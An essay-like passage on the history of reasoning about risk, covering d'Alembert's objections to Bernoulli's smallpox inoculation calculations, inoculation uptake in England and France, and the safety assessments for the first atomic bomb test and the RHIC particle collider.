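D'Alembert's second objection would apply even if every year of life counted the same whenever it came. In his 1768 memoir on the duration of life, he imagined a lottery in which half the players die immediately after the draw and the other half live for 100 years, or, in another version, 1,000. A player's expected life is 50 years in the first version and 500 in the second. Both are more than anyone of any age can ordinarily expect, but d'Alembert asked who would want to enter. He also asked a milder form of the question, whether being sure of 50 more years is really equal to having an even chance of living 100 more or dying within the hour.

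D'Alembert's explanation was that ordinary life spreads the danger of death thinly over a long time, while the lottery concentrates half of it in a single moment. He wrote that everyone takes account of this without thinking, but that all the calculators had ignored it. The lottery's prize of 1,000 years of life was pure fantasy in 1768, although the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a life expectancy of 1,400 years in a 2026 paper on AI.

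Bernoulli should have seen the force of this objection, since his 1738 memoir argued that extra money is worth less the more one has, and the same may be true of extra years of life. If the worth of a life grows as the square root of its length, an even chance of 100 years or immediate death is worth only as much as 25 years for certain, and most young adults, who can expect to live longer than that, would do better to refuse the gamble. The logarithm Bernoulli used for money in 1738 cannot be applied to years of life so simply, because it makes immediate death infinitely bad. But in 1760 he made no such adjustment and valued every year equally.

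Time preference explains d'Alembert's refusal better than the square root does. Under the square root, an even chance of death or 1,000 years of life is worth 250 certain years, so a person that averse to risk should accept the lottery. At a discount rate of 3% a year, even an endless life is worth only about twice as much as a certain 23 or 24 years. Anyone sure of living longer than that should refuse an even chance of death, however long the prize.

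D'Alembert had a different theory, which fits his example badly. He thought the usual rules of probability were wrong. In *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities* (1768), he denied that one chance in 2,000 of winning a million écus was as good as an even chance of winning 1,000 écus, although the expected winnings are the same, and said nobody should hesitate to take the second. He had read five or six solutions to the coin game that Bernoulli discussed in 1738, and none satisfied him. He thought very small probabilities should often count as nothing. But the chance of death in his lottery is one half, so the example supports Bernoulli's approach to gambling better than his own.

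The lottery shows that a higher average is not always a better prospect. To argue that this matters for smallpox, d'Alembert relied on a second invented case. In the *Réflexions* he described a world in which people can live to 100 and smallpox is the only fatal disease. It kills the same number of people every year, so the average life is 50 years. Inoculation at birth kills one child in five and lets all the others reach 100, which raises the average to 80. He doubted that anybody would accept this for himself or his children, because he thought a one in five chance of dying within a fortnight was enough to offset the certainty of living to 100 afterwards.

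They would not obviously be wrong to accept. The person with the square-root valuation would take the operation, because he values it at 64 certain years and refusal at about 44. Someone who discounts at 3% a year would also take it. At 5%, refusal is very slightly better. D'Alembert's intuition is therefore reasonable for people who discount the future at a little over 5%, and his example proves that the average cannot decide the question for everybody.

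Real inoculation was much better than the operation in d'Alembert's example. There, smallpox takes twenty years to kill as many of those who refuse as inoculation kills in its first fortnight. With Bernoulli's rates and a 1 in 100 risk of dying from inoculation, it takes eight months. In that case, risk aversion is no reason to refuse, because waiting for smallpox is also a gamble, and a worse one for anyone who expects to care about living past the first year. D'Alembert admitted that the real risk was far smaller than in his example, but said that the real gain was smaller too and that the decision depended on the ratio between them. He was right, but he also said that the ratio was difficult to determine, when rough bounds would have been enough.

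### The citizen and the State

In D'Alembert's imaginary world, the State would gain enormously if it lost a fifth of its children and the rest stayed healthy until the age of 100, whichever children died. Which ones died would matter a great deal to each citizen, whose first concern is self-preservation. D'Alembert concluded that people had confused the State's interest with the citizen's, and that the two needed separate calculations. He mentioned Bernoulli's claim that inoculation would still be worthwhile if it killed about one in ten, because it would still lengthen the average life by a few days. D'Alembert thought this might be of some use to the State, but he called a measure that no citizen could be persuaded to adopt "a kind of political chimera".

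From this he argued that no sovereign could force even the lowliest subject to be inoculated, as long as inoculation might kill. He thought people misused the maxim that private good must give way to public good. In his view, a citizen owed it to the State to risk his life only when the need was most pressing, such as to defend it from destruction.

This objection has lasted best. It shows that a good average does not entitle anyone to impose the risk, but it does not really show a conflict between the State's interests and the individual's. If every child faces the same one in five chance of death and the same prospect of a long life, the rise in the average is also each child's expected gain, so the State's calculation and the individual's come out the same. They differ only if people mind an early death more than the lost years suggest, and a State that cared about its citizens would have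 to consider that too. Bernoulli's remark about children useless to the State is a clearer case of conflict, because there the State values a life differently from the person living it.

The interests also diverge when people face unequal risks, and d'Alembert had evidence that the risks were unequal. Of ninety members of the Academy who had died after the age of fifty, none had died of smallpox. Bernoulli put deaths in Basel at no more than one patient in twelve. One physician who supported inoculation said that people in the south of France did not fear smallpox, although others described an epidemic in Montpellier that had killed half of its patients. D'Alembert guessed that among fashionable people in Paris, whose habits he considered unhealthy, it killed one patient in four. A man of fifty can learn very little about his own chances from an average over a whole population of newborns.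 But this is a reason to do the calculation separately for different ages and places, and d'Alembert asked for registers that would make that possible.

D'Alembert restricted the State less than he first appears to. He said it had even less right to forbid inoculation than to require it. He thought it should do all it could to support a hospital where volunteers were inoculated, even if one in 300 of them died, and that it might encourage them by promising honours to the dead or rewards to their families. Physicians should consider private risks only when advising a patient, not when advising the State.

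D'Alembert also thought the State should inoculate foundlings, who had "no father but the State", provided that physicians first chose those fit for the operation, as they would for anyone else's children. Bernoulli had proposed almost the same thing. The children could not consent, and d'Alembert defended the plan because it would lengthen many of their lives. His defence is very close to the argument from averages, which he thought no one should press on a father.

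### The father's reproach

La Condamine had written that he did not see how a reasonable father could hesitate. D'Alembert answered that a father has more to fear than his son's death. In the *Réflexions* he compared a father whose son dies of inoculation with one whose son dies of natural smallpox. Both may reproach themselves, but the first has hastened the death of the person he loved most, while the second has only let it happen because he did not dare to risk causing it. Even if a father were ten thousand times as likely to face the second reproach as the first, d'Alembert was unsure that this would justify him in his own eyes after the operation had killed his son, and even less sure that it would console a mother.

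Supporters of inoculation answered with comparisons. They said that a father who marries off his daughter exposes her to death in childbirth, a greater danger than inoculation. D'Alembert replied that marriage follows the intention of nature and that the human race would soon die out without it, whereas it would survive without inoculation. When supporters said that merchants risk their lives at sea to get rich, he replied that this was the merchants' business and that people who stayed at home might be just as wise. Supporters also pointed out that patients sometimes died after being bled as a precaution. He replied that bleeding was healthy in itself and killed only through the surgeon's clumsiness, while a person who died of inoculation died of the disease he had been given.

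Only the last of these replies touches on the difference between killing and letting die. The one about childbirth appeals to nature, but a father doesn't marry off his daughter to save the human race. The one about merchants concerns adults who choose for themselves, but the question was about children. D'Alembert's odds of ten thousand to one are much harder to accept from the sons' side. If every father in a large country followed the feeling he describes, ten thousand boys would die of smallpox for each one who avoided being killed by inoculation, and they would be no better off because their fathers were less to blame.

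D'Alembert was describing what a father feels, however, not arguing that a father ought to refuse inoculation. He said nobody had the right to blame a father who refused, and that it would be just as wrong to blame one who had the courage or prudence to go ahead. The choice would depend on whether the man loved his son as a son or as an heir, and whether from tenderness or from duty. A large family was a strong reason for inoculation, since the more children a man had, the more likely he was to lose one to smallpox.

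If smallpox kills one child in thirteen and inoculation kills one in a hundred, a father of six has about a 38% chance of losing at least one child to smallpox if he declines inoculation, and about a 6% chance of losing at least one to inoculation if he accepts it. With a single child, the chances are about 8% and 1%. The ratio between the two risks hardly changes, but the father of six is much more likely to face reproach whichever way he decides.

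### A supporter of inoculation

D'Alembert concluded that inoculation "deserves to be encouraged". People have often taken him for its opponent because he attacks the arguments for it in two long parts of the *Réflexions*. He said plainly that he aimed those parts only at mathematicians who rushed to turn the matter into equations, and that the advantages of inoculation were real even though they could not be calculated exactly. He also reported from personal knowledge that Frederick II of Prussia favoured the practice, contrary to a hostile pamphlet's claim.

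D'Alembert based his own case for inoculation on the claim that nobody died of it when a careful physician gave it to a suitable patient. He thought its supporters should say this instead of conceding that inoculation could kill. If that was true, there would be no immediate danger to weigh against a distant gain, and none of his objections would apply. He cited Théodore Tronchin, a famous Swiss inoculator, who had told him he would stop inoculating if a single patient died in his hands. Another inoculator, Angelo Gatti, had written that even one death in a thousand would be a frightening risk.

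The evidence for this was poor. The Edinburgh physician Alexander Monro counted 72 deaths among 5,554 people inoculated in and around the city, or one in 77. He blamed half of these on other causes, such as the patient's imprudence or the operator's ignorance, which still left about one death in 155. D'Alembert supposed that many of the remaining deaths must also have had some other cause, since the London inoculation hospital had lost only one patient in 340. He explained the London deaths by infection in the wards and a failure to choose patients carefully. On this reasoning, any death can count as proof that somebody was careless, so no number of deaths could refute the claim. A few pages earlier, he had mocked the same habit in others, asking what people would think of a father who said that his son had died after inoculation but would surely have died that month anyway.

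D'Alembert was more convincing about what to do next. He wanted physicians to record the age, constitution and fate of everyone they treated for smallpox, and parish registers to state each person's age and cause of death and whether they had been inoculated. After many years, people could use these records to see whether the inoculated lived longer than others. He could consistently accept average life as the test here because he was by then assuming that the operation itself killed nobody. But he overlooked that inoculators chose healthy patients, who would probably have lived longer than average even without inoculation.

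If it turned out that even a careful inoculation could kill, D'Alembert would neither advise anyone to have it nor talk anyone out of it. He thought the State should still encourage the practice, because that was the only way to find out more. If experience later counted against inoculation, nobody would have reason to regret trying it, since it had been more likely to succeed than to do harm.

### Diderot, Bernoulli and later readers

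People began misreading d'Alembert's objections almost at once. Denis Diderot, his former co-editor on the *Encyclopédie*, heard that d'Alembert had read his paper in November 1760 and called it a dishonest act in a letter to Sophie Volland. *Pour une relecture de la querelle du XVIIIe siècle sur l'inoculation* (Raschi, 2022) describes the reply Diderot wrote the following year, which set out both men's positions as a conversation. Diderot concluded that d'Alembert plainly did not know what the operation was and had never seen anyone inoculated. He meant the reply for the *Correspondance littéraire*, his friend Grimm's subscription newsletter, but according to *Jean Le Rond d'Alembert on Probability and Statistics* it did not appear there.

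The jibe has some force against d'Alembert, who later insisted that careful inoculators lost no patients, but it doesn't weaken his argument about time, which doesn't depend on having watched a surgeon work. Diderot's reply is stronger on probability. In *Sur deux mémoires de d'Alembert* (1761), he asked at what point a small probability stops counting as nothing, and by what rule it grows after that. In Diderot's account, d'Alembert leaves the answer to experience and admits that this would take centuries of observation.

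This matters for inoculation because d'Alembert's own calculation in its favour ends by treating a very small danger as no danger at all. Ignoring such a danger once may do little harm, but after fourteen times, as in Bernoulli's thought experiment, the combined danger is no longer small. D'Alembert gave no rule for deciding when to stop ignoring small dangers.

Bernoulli never answered d'Alembert at length. In the preface to the *Réflexions*, published after Bernoulli's additions of 1765, d'Alembert complained that his opponent had so far replied only with unkind remarks and had given no reasons. He offered to accept the verdict of any eminent European mathematician except Bernoulli, who was a party to the dispute. A year later Bernoulli wrote his angry letter to Euler. It was a pity that they did not engage further, because Bernoulli's theory of 1738 could have made d'Alembert's doubts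 about gambling with life precise, and Bernoulli's table could have shown how early the benefits came.

Historians have judged d'Alembert very differently. Raschi quotes Jean Mayer, who thought the errors in the two memoirs of 1761 proved how unreceptive d'Alembert was to the subtleties of probability, and Éric Brian, who attributed his reluctance to a concern for rigour. Both views are partly right. Rohrbasser (2011), in *Les hasards de la variole*, treats him as a model sceptic about applying mathematics to decisions about human life. Fressoz (2025), in *Variole retour sur 2 siècles d'inoculation et de vaccination*, gives more weight to his distinction between the State's interest and the individual's, and presents Bernoulli's memoir as written from the State's point of view.

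The label "sceptic" fits d'Alembert's remarks on Bernoulli's averages better than his practice, since he devised his own life-table method and calculated the monthly danger of smallpox in Paris. The record may also be incomplete. Pradier and colleagues (2008) point out in *Exposé succinct et inédit de la contestation* that earlier historians neglected d'Alembert's last memoirs on the subject and manuscript letters about an incident at the Academy in December 1762.

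## How England and France decided about inoculation

The dispute between Bernoulli and d'Alembert had little effect on how many people chose inoculation. Rusnock (2002), in *Vital Accounts*, finds that apart from this dispute, numbers played a fairly small part in the French debate, and that the difficult mathematics discouraged French doctors from using them. The English had by then been deciding about inoculation for almost forty years, and they had figures nearly from the start.

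### Figures from the inoculators

James Jurin, a London physician and secretary of the Royal Society, supplied most of these figures. He asked doctors, clergymen and gentlemen around the country to send him the name, age and address of everyone inoculated near them, along with the course and outcome of the illness. Spadafora's *Mortality data, risk probability, and the psychology of assent* gives Jurin's totals after about five years. Natural smallpox had killed 2,957 of 18,089 patients, about one in six, while inoculation had killed 14 of 724, about one in 52. Rusnock says Jurin's work was arguably the first use of numbers to evaluate a medical procedure.

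Isaac Massey, apothecary to a London school, objected that Jurin's comparison was unfair because the burial lists mixed well-nursed patients with the poor and sickly, whom inoculators turned away. Massey reckoned that among comparable patients natural smallpox killed only about one in 42. If so, inoculation had almost no advantage, and none for someone who might never catch smallpox. He later reported a similar rate, one in 40, among patients aged 5 to 18. But smallpox was least deadly at about those ages, so his figures were too low for small children. He was right that a fair comparison required the inoculated and the naturally infected to be alike, but nobody in the 1720s had the records to make one.

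In 1733 the physician David Hartley applied the English figures to his own town, Bury St Edmunds. He calculated that if 3,000 people there had not had smallpox, inoculating them all would kill about 60, and leaving them alone would kill 500. For the second number, he assumed that all of them would catch the disease. Martin Warren, another doctor in the town, replied that Jurin's correspondents had set out to deceive him, and that smallpox had killed only 124 of 1,683 patients in Bury. He then excluded 79 of those deaths, mostly because the victims were poor or old. La Condamine explained away deaths from inoculation similarly, so each side could get a low figure for the risk it preferred. The town did not take up inoculation.

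La Condamine made the comparison famous in France. *Risk and the Masses* (Fressoz 2010) gives his figures as a 1 in 9 chance of dying of natural smallpox and a 1 in 300 chance of dying from the operation. The English version of La Condamine's memoir has slightly different figures. He wanted each reader to judge the numbers alone, away from salon chatter.

Readers had good reasons not to rely on the inoculation statistics. The inoculators had produced them, and every total depended on somebody's opinion about what had caused each death. A death rate also left out much of what people wanted to know. Smallpox could mean a few spots or a ruined face, and families wanted to see where an inoculated patient fell between the two.

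People therefore looked at individual inoculations for themselves. *Comment sommes-nous devenus modernes ?*, by Fressoz, describes families who kept hour-by-hour journals of an inoculation and passed them around. In Besançon in 1764, the Marquis de Puricelli grew so tired of curious callers that he uncovered his daughter's arms for them to inspect. Inoculators, who were competing for a few rich patients, also published one another's accidents. This gossip revealed complications that were hidden in the totals, but it could not show how common they were because uneventful inoculations were not newsworthy.

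### French uptake and the restriction of 1763

By 1758, after four years of campaigning, La Condamine counted fewer than 100 people inoculated in Paris. Ten years later the figure for the whole of France was just over 1,000. Bennett (2020), in *Fire with Fire*, puts the English total at a few thousand in the 1740s and hundreds of thousands in the 1760s. More people were inoculated in the French colonies than in France, because from 1756 planters had thousands of slaves inoculated who, unlike most people in France, could not refuse.

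England and France differed partly because of who recommended inoculation. Eriksen notes that physicians promoted it in England, whereas in France most of the medical corporations opposed it and its advocates were philosophers or foreign doctors. Local epidemics also mattered. English interest had faded by the 1730s and revived when smallpox returned in the early 1740s. When smallpox threatened the small town of Wotton-under-Edge in 1756, the parish paid a surgeon five shillings a head to inoculate the poor. He inoculated 336 people, two of whom died. Edward Jenner, an eight-year-old orphan at the town school, was inoculated the next year.

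In Paris, the smallpox outbreak of 1762 and 1763 brought inoculators more patients, but some people suspected that inoculation had caused the outbreak. In June 1763 the Parlement of Paris, the chief law court, suspended the practice until the Faculties of Medicine and Theology had given their opinions. The Faculty of Medicine chose twelve commissioners, six for inoculation and six against, who sent questionnaires to doctors across Europe. Most replies were cautiously favourable, yet the commissioners produced two opposing reports. The Faculty voted about two to one for allowing inoculation, but the minority asked for more information from abroad, and nobody ever formally broke the deadlock. The Parlement lifted its ban in 1768.

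More evidence did not bring agreement because the dispute was also about what doctors should be allowed to do, which no count of deaths could settle. One treatise from the Faculty argued that doctors could use violent remedies on a sick person, who was already in danger, but should not make a healthy person ill.

In 1765 the Duchess of Boufflers, who had been inoculated, caught smallpox. Horace Walpole reported that Paris talked of nothing else for a month. A single case was little evidence of how often inoculation failed, and Bernoulli's conclusion would have held even if it failed often. By his figures, an operation that killed one patient in a hundred would still lengthen the average life if it protected only one in ten. But supporters had promised lifelong immunity, and her case was enough to disprove that.

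### Infection of bystanders

The calculations so far count only the danger to the patient, but inoculated people could also infect others who had agreed to nothing.

Supporters of inoculation answered the charge that it sacrificed a few people for the rest by saying that nobody picked out the victims. Each person accepted the same small risk for the sake of greater safety, without knowing who would die. This is a good argument about adults who choose for themselves, but it is much weaker for children, and it doesn't cover neighbours who might catch smallpox from them. Le Hoc, an opponent writing in 1763, complained that permitting inoculation let a person please himself at the expense of everyone who breathed the same air. He also predicted that each inoculation would spread infection and so give other people a reason to be inoculated, making smallpox "eternal and universal".

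The worst cases of inoculated patients infecting others come from an inoculator, Thomas Dimsdale. His *Thoughts on General and Partial Inoculations* (1776) describes a farmer near Hertford who inoculated everyone in a village who could pay and told the others that they could not catch smallpox from his patients. The whole neighbourhood caught it and several people died. The same farmer told another patient that he could safely go home. The man's wife died, and their five children all fell ill but recovered. Dimsdale had a motive for telling these stories, because he wanted the government to license inoculators and shut out untrained rivals. Still, he admitted that inoculation could kill bystanders even though he strongly supported it.

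Inoculated people could infect others, but so could uninoculated people who caught smallpox later. Where the disease was always present, each natural case must have led to about one more on average, or smallpox would have died out or kept growing. By Bernoulli's figures, about eight newborns in thirteen would catch it at some point, so inoculating a child prevented about 0.6 later infections in other people. Inoculation therefore reduced the danger to others only if each inoculated child infected fewer than 0.6 people on average. A patient who stayed in isolation for two weeks would infect far fewer than that. The farmer's patient who went home apparently infected his wife and five children, about ten times that number. In a village that smallpox rarely reached, inoculation prevented few later infections, so any it caused were almost entirely added harm.

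This is why Dimsdale wanted to inoculate all the willing inhabitants of a village on the same day, with separate lodgings for anyone unfit for the operation. The danger would be over in about three weeks, and he thought the village should repeat the mass inoculation every five or six years. He wanted rich families who inoculated at home to give public notice, so that others could keep away. Some New England towns went further and let bystanders vote on proposals to inoculate. They also required quarantine, with red flags to mark the cases.

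This was not practical in London, and Dimsdale opposed a plan to inoculate the poor in their own crowded homes. Smallpox deaths there rose from the 1760s, in number and as a share of all deaths, and some people blamed inoculation. They may have been partly right, but the city also attracted young people who had never had smallpox, so we cannot tell from the burial lists how many deaths inoculation added. The surgeons who sailed with the first British settlers to Australia took smallpox matter for inoculation. Bennett thinks the surgeons may have been indirectly responsible for the epidemic that struck Aboriginal people near the settlement in 1789.

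### Lighter cuts, royal patients and cowpox

Meanwhile, the operation became much less dangerous to the patient. In Suffolk, the apothecary Robert Sutton and his sons made a shallow cut instead of a deep one, dropped most of the bleeding and purging, and sent patients outdoors. They also lowered the price, to as little as half a guinea for people who arranged their own board and nursing. Between 1760 and 1767 they reportedly inoculated 55,000 people, six of whom died, or about one in 9,000.

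That figure is too good, as Bernoulli's comparison with ordinary deaths shows. Even at the death rate of people in their early twenties, a little over 1% a year, about fifty of the Suttons' patients would have been expected to die within a month of the operation anyway. The six must be only the deaths the Suttons blamed on inoculation. But the improvement was probably real, since others reported it too. In America, Benjamin Gale said a gentler method had reduced deaths from one in 100 to about one in 800.

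Most of the great families of Europe waited until smallpox had struck one of their own. In 1767 it killed a daughter and a daughter-in-law of the Empress Maria Theresa and scarred the Empress. The next year she had her younger children inoculated in Vienna, after a doctor had tried the operation on groups of charity children. That same year, Catherine the Great brought the English doctor Thomas Dimsdale to St Petersburg to inoculate her and paid him £10,000. The French royal family held out until Louis XV died of smallpox in 1774, and his successor, Louis XVI, had himself inoculated soon afterwards.

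Jenner published his work on the cowpox vaccine in 1798. The vaccine protected against smallpox without causing it, so it removed the danger to bystanders and most of the danger to the patient. By 1803 France had vaccinated nearly 500,000 people, several hundred times as many as it had inoculated by the late 1760s.

This is hard to see as a victory for Bernoulli's argument. Falling risk was not the only cause, since English demand was already growing in the 1740s, when surgeons still cut deeply. But the French government told people that vaccination carried no danger, rather than asking them to accept a small danger for a larger benefit. D'Alembert had wanted supporters to argue for inoculation in the same way. Fressoz shows that the official vaccine committee maintained this claim by controlling information. Reports of ulcers and rashes got lost on their way to Paris, and newspapers needed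 the committee's approval to publish on the subject. Vaccination from arm to arm could also pass on syphilis, which the committee acknowledged only after scandals in the 1860s. When the French parliament debated compulsory vaccination from the 1880s, supporters still presented it as free of risk, so nobody had to decide whether the State could impose an operation that sometimes killed.

### The cost of waiting for a safer method

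For most people who refused inoculation in the 1750s, waiting was a bad bet, even though a much safer method, the Suttons' lighter cut, did arrive. At Bernoulli's rates, a child who had never had smallpox and lived where it was common had about an 8% chance of dying of it in the roughly eight years between La Condamine's memoir and the Suttons' method, leaving other diseases aside. If inoculation killed one in 100, waiting for even a perfectly safe replacement made sense only if it was due within about eight months. At Jurin's rate of one in 52, the limit was about sixteen months. A family in a remote village could reasonably wait much longer, and many English families did put off inoculation until smallpox came near.

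The number of lives France lost by delaying inoculation can only be estimated roughly. The *Encyclopédie* blamed the neglect of inoculation for 25,000 deaths a year. Bernoulli claimed that inoculation would be worth 60,000 people a year, which implies about 560,000 births, and smallpox would kill some 43,000 of those children. If inoculation killed one newborn in a hundred, those deaths would cancel about 13% of the lives saved. Each year of delay therefore meant a net loss of between 22,000 and 37,000 lives, or about 1 million to 1.6 million over the 44 years between La Condamine's memoir and Jenner's book.

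These totals overstate what France could have saved, because they assume that every newborn was inoculated and that none of them infected anyone else. Black was at least as optimistic in *Observations médicales et politiques sur la petite vérole*, where he claimed that general inoculation could save 2,000 people in London in a single year and 392,000 in Europe. His London figure is almost as high as the average yearly number of smallpox deaths in Dimsdale's table, so it allows for almost no failures or deaths from the operation.

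If everybody had waited for a safer method, it would probably have taken longer to arrive, and none of these figures include that delay. Inoculators learned that light cuts worked better than deep ones by treating large groups of people and watching what happened. They also came across country people in whom inoculation would not take because they had already had cowpox, which gave Jenner the clue that led to vaccination.

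## The first atomic bomb test and the particle colliders

If a million people each run an independent 1 in 100 risk of death, about 10,000 of them die, give or take 100, and society goes on. If they all share a single 1 in 100 risk, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 either way. Each person's chance of dying is the same too, so someone who cared only about himself would have no reason to prefer independent risks to a shared one. If the shared risk is worse, it must be because of what happens to other people, including those not yet born.

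Shared risks are also harder to learn about. If inoculation kills 1 person in 100, a thousand inoculations leave about ten deaths to count. But if a thousand people survive a single shared gamble, they learn almost nothing about its risk, since they would probably have survived whether it was 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. When the whole world shares the risk, nobody can keep the registers that d'Alembert wanted, and people have to rely mostly on theory.

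### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists were meeting at Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs when one of them, Edward Teller, asked what such a bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. A hot enough explosion might start fusion in the air nearby, which would heat the next layer of air, and so on around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled that the two men thought further experiments were needed to confirm that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

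Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, meanwhile calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. He described this in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*) and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him. The best-known version of the argument is in a 1946 report by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, written a year after the test.

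The three men compared the rate at which fusion would heat the air with the rate at which hot electrons would lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The burning could spread only if the heating was faster than the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they used a generous guess based on the size of the nucleus. Even with that guess, the losses were always greater than the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the "safety factor", shrank as the air got hotter, but only bombs far more powerful than those then planned could produce the most worrying temperatures.

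Later work made the case much stronger. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found it even less likely than Teller had assumed. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) reported a computer calculation by the Livermore weapons laboratory for an explosion of 375 megatons, nearly 19,000 times as powerful as the first test. The laboratory deliberately set the reaction rates too high, and the burning still died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. The physicists of 1945 were right, although they had to go ahead without the measurements.

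### Compton's limit of three in a million

Compton is often said to have put a number on the risk he would accept. The story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In Buck's account, Compton had decided to stop if the chance of destroying the world was more than three in a million, and the calculations gave slightly less. She also quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. That remark is hard to reconcile with the three-in-a-million limit, because it seems to rule out any risk at all.

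There are good reasons to doubt the number. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Philip Ball points out in Nautilus that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. The 1946 report contains no probability of disaster and nothing from which anyone could calculate one.

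The physicist Adrian Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably said it. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argues that Compton would have corrected a false story that made him look like a gambler with the future of humanity, and apparently he never did. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton must have made the figure up "off the top of his head". Bethe had also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations, which would explain why Compton went on worrying. Most likely, the figure Compton gave Buck was the risk he thought tolerable and was not based on any calculation. Some retellings change the figure to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

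Three in a million is a stricter limit than it looks. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, in a war that was killing millions every year. Someone who believed that the bomb would save a million lives, and who cared only about expected deaths, would have accepted a risk of up to about 1 in 2,300. Anyone who believed that and still stopped at three in a million was treating the end of the world as far worse than the sum of the deaths in it.

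### The collider reviews

The next scare came in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The physicist Frank Wilczek seems to have started it by accident. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he was trying to calm fears about black holes when he added that the collisions might produce "strangelets", though he did not think a disaster plausible. In July *The Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), the article itself was not inflammatory, and it mentioned that Brookhaven's director had already appointed a committee to look into the matter. The committee had four members, including Wilczek.

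A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged one would attract nuclei, turn them into more strange matter and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. For this to happen, according to Jaffe, Busza and colleagues in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the committee's revised report, all four of these conditions would have to hold. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps must last long enough to do harm, the stable form must have a negative charge, and collisions must be able to make it. They thought each condition unlikely. They also considered whether collisions could create a black hole, and found gravity far too weak for that. The third scenario they considered was a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed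 of light.

The committee also argued from observation. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Jaffe and colleagues estimated about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei there, at energies that older accelerators had reached, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ collisions of gold nuclei in RHIC's planned ten years. But a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up, while one made by two beams meeting head-on could be almost at rest. Three other physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets made there would end up inside new stars and destroy them in something like a supernova, but astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this they concluded that the chance of a sudden catastrophe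 over RHIC's ten years was below 2 in 100 million.

They called this bound safe and stringent. Kent multiplied it by the number of people alive:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120.

The bound therefore allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought the government clearly would not have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, say through a radiation leak. He guessed that most people would put the acceptable number below about ten. The same calculation applies to the other bounds he discusses.

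| Basis of the bound | Highest chance of disaster in ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon, favourable assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, sudden disaster | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| The Moon, less favourable assumptions | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| The Moon, least favourable assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

The physicists had plainly not thought about the numbers in this way. The first version of the committee's report said that a bound of 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error, and that the supernova bound was 100 million times lower than safety required. But 100 million times that bound is 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but if the risk were as high as their bound allowed, it would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. De Rújula responded to Kent's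 objection by calling it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

The calculation is not absurd, but its answer is easy to misread because, as Kent stresses, a bound is not an estimate. The Moon's survival is consistent with a risk of exactly zero, which is what current physics implies, so it would be wrong to say that RHIC was expected to kill 120 people. Kent argues that if the bound is the only reassurance available, the risk must be acceptable even if it is as high as the bound. D'Alembert had the same problem, since the absence of deaths among his 1,200 inoculated patients could not prove that the risk was below 1 in 1,200. In a 2015 note, Kent points out that if the risk had been exactly at the committee's bounds, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. To be 95% sure, the committee would have needed bounds three times as high, which would raise the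 60,000 in the table to 180,000.

After Kent's criticisms, the committee withdrew its reassuring remarks about the bounds. In the revised report, Jaffe and colleagues decline to say what risk would be acceptable or to weigh the probability of disaster against its severity, and they base their case on the physics. They also admit that the observations would prove nothing if strangelets had certain unlucky properties. Kent (2000) makes clear in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that such loopholes do not weaken the theoretical case. He did not dispute the science in the revised report, but he objected that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original version and that Brookhaven, as far as he knew, never asked for authorisation again.

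Kent also looked for a standard in existing policy. British rules for storing radioactive waste called for continued efforts to reduce risks until they were below one in a million a year, for accidents that might typically kill about five people. Scaling this up to an accident that kills six billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The comparison shows how casually the physicists had treated the bounds, but it is a poor guide to the right limit, because accepting a little more danger from a waste store brings no great benefit. Kent concedes that the benefits of RHIC might justify a higher risk, but says that they could never make the risk negligible, as its defenders had claimed it was.

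Some people involved in collider policy compared the risk with the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which is perhaps one in a billion a year. They thought a smaller artificial risk was acceptable. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everyone dies of something. He was right, because we can't judge whether an avoidable risk is worth taking by comparing it with one that nobody can avoid.

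### Errors in the safety analysis

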